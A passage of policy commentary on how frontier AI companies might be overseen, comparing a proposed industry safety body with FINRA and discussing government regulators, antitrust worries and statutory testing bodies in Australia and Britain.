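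The companies are copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that FINRA has thousands of members and public-interest directors who can resist a few powerful firms. He thinks nobody would trust six AI companies to define safety for themselves. His version would add banks, hospitals, government laboratories and public-interest groups. If the companies rejected their advice, these new members could say so publicly or take the matter to a government overseer.

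Nguyen's additions would help, but oversight by a government regulator matters most. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to run, and a regulator backed the nuclear industry's private inspectors. The AI companies' body would have no such regulator. Meta and many developers of open models would be outside the scheme at first, so it might restrain only companies already willing to be restrained. If it later covered the others, they could complain that their rivals had written the rules. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has already warned that AI companies' requests for antitrust exemptions could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

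A statutory testing body would give experts the most authority, because companies could not lawfully turn them away and a minister could not simply close it. Australia plans to keep its testers separate from the regulator that imposes penalties, and a British parliamentary committee wants a similar division. But neither an Australian nor a British regulator would have much power over a model that a company trained in California and kept for its own use.

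Much also depends on which models the act covers. Australia has not yet set a threshold and describes frontier AI only as the most sophisticated models at the edge of current capability. That description could exclude a cheaper model that is a year behind the best but can still help someone make a biological weapon.
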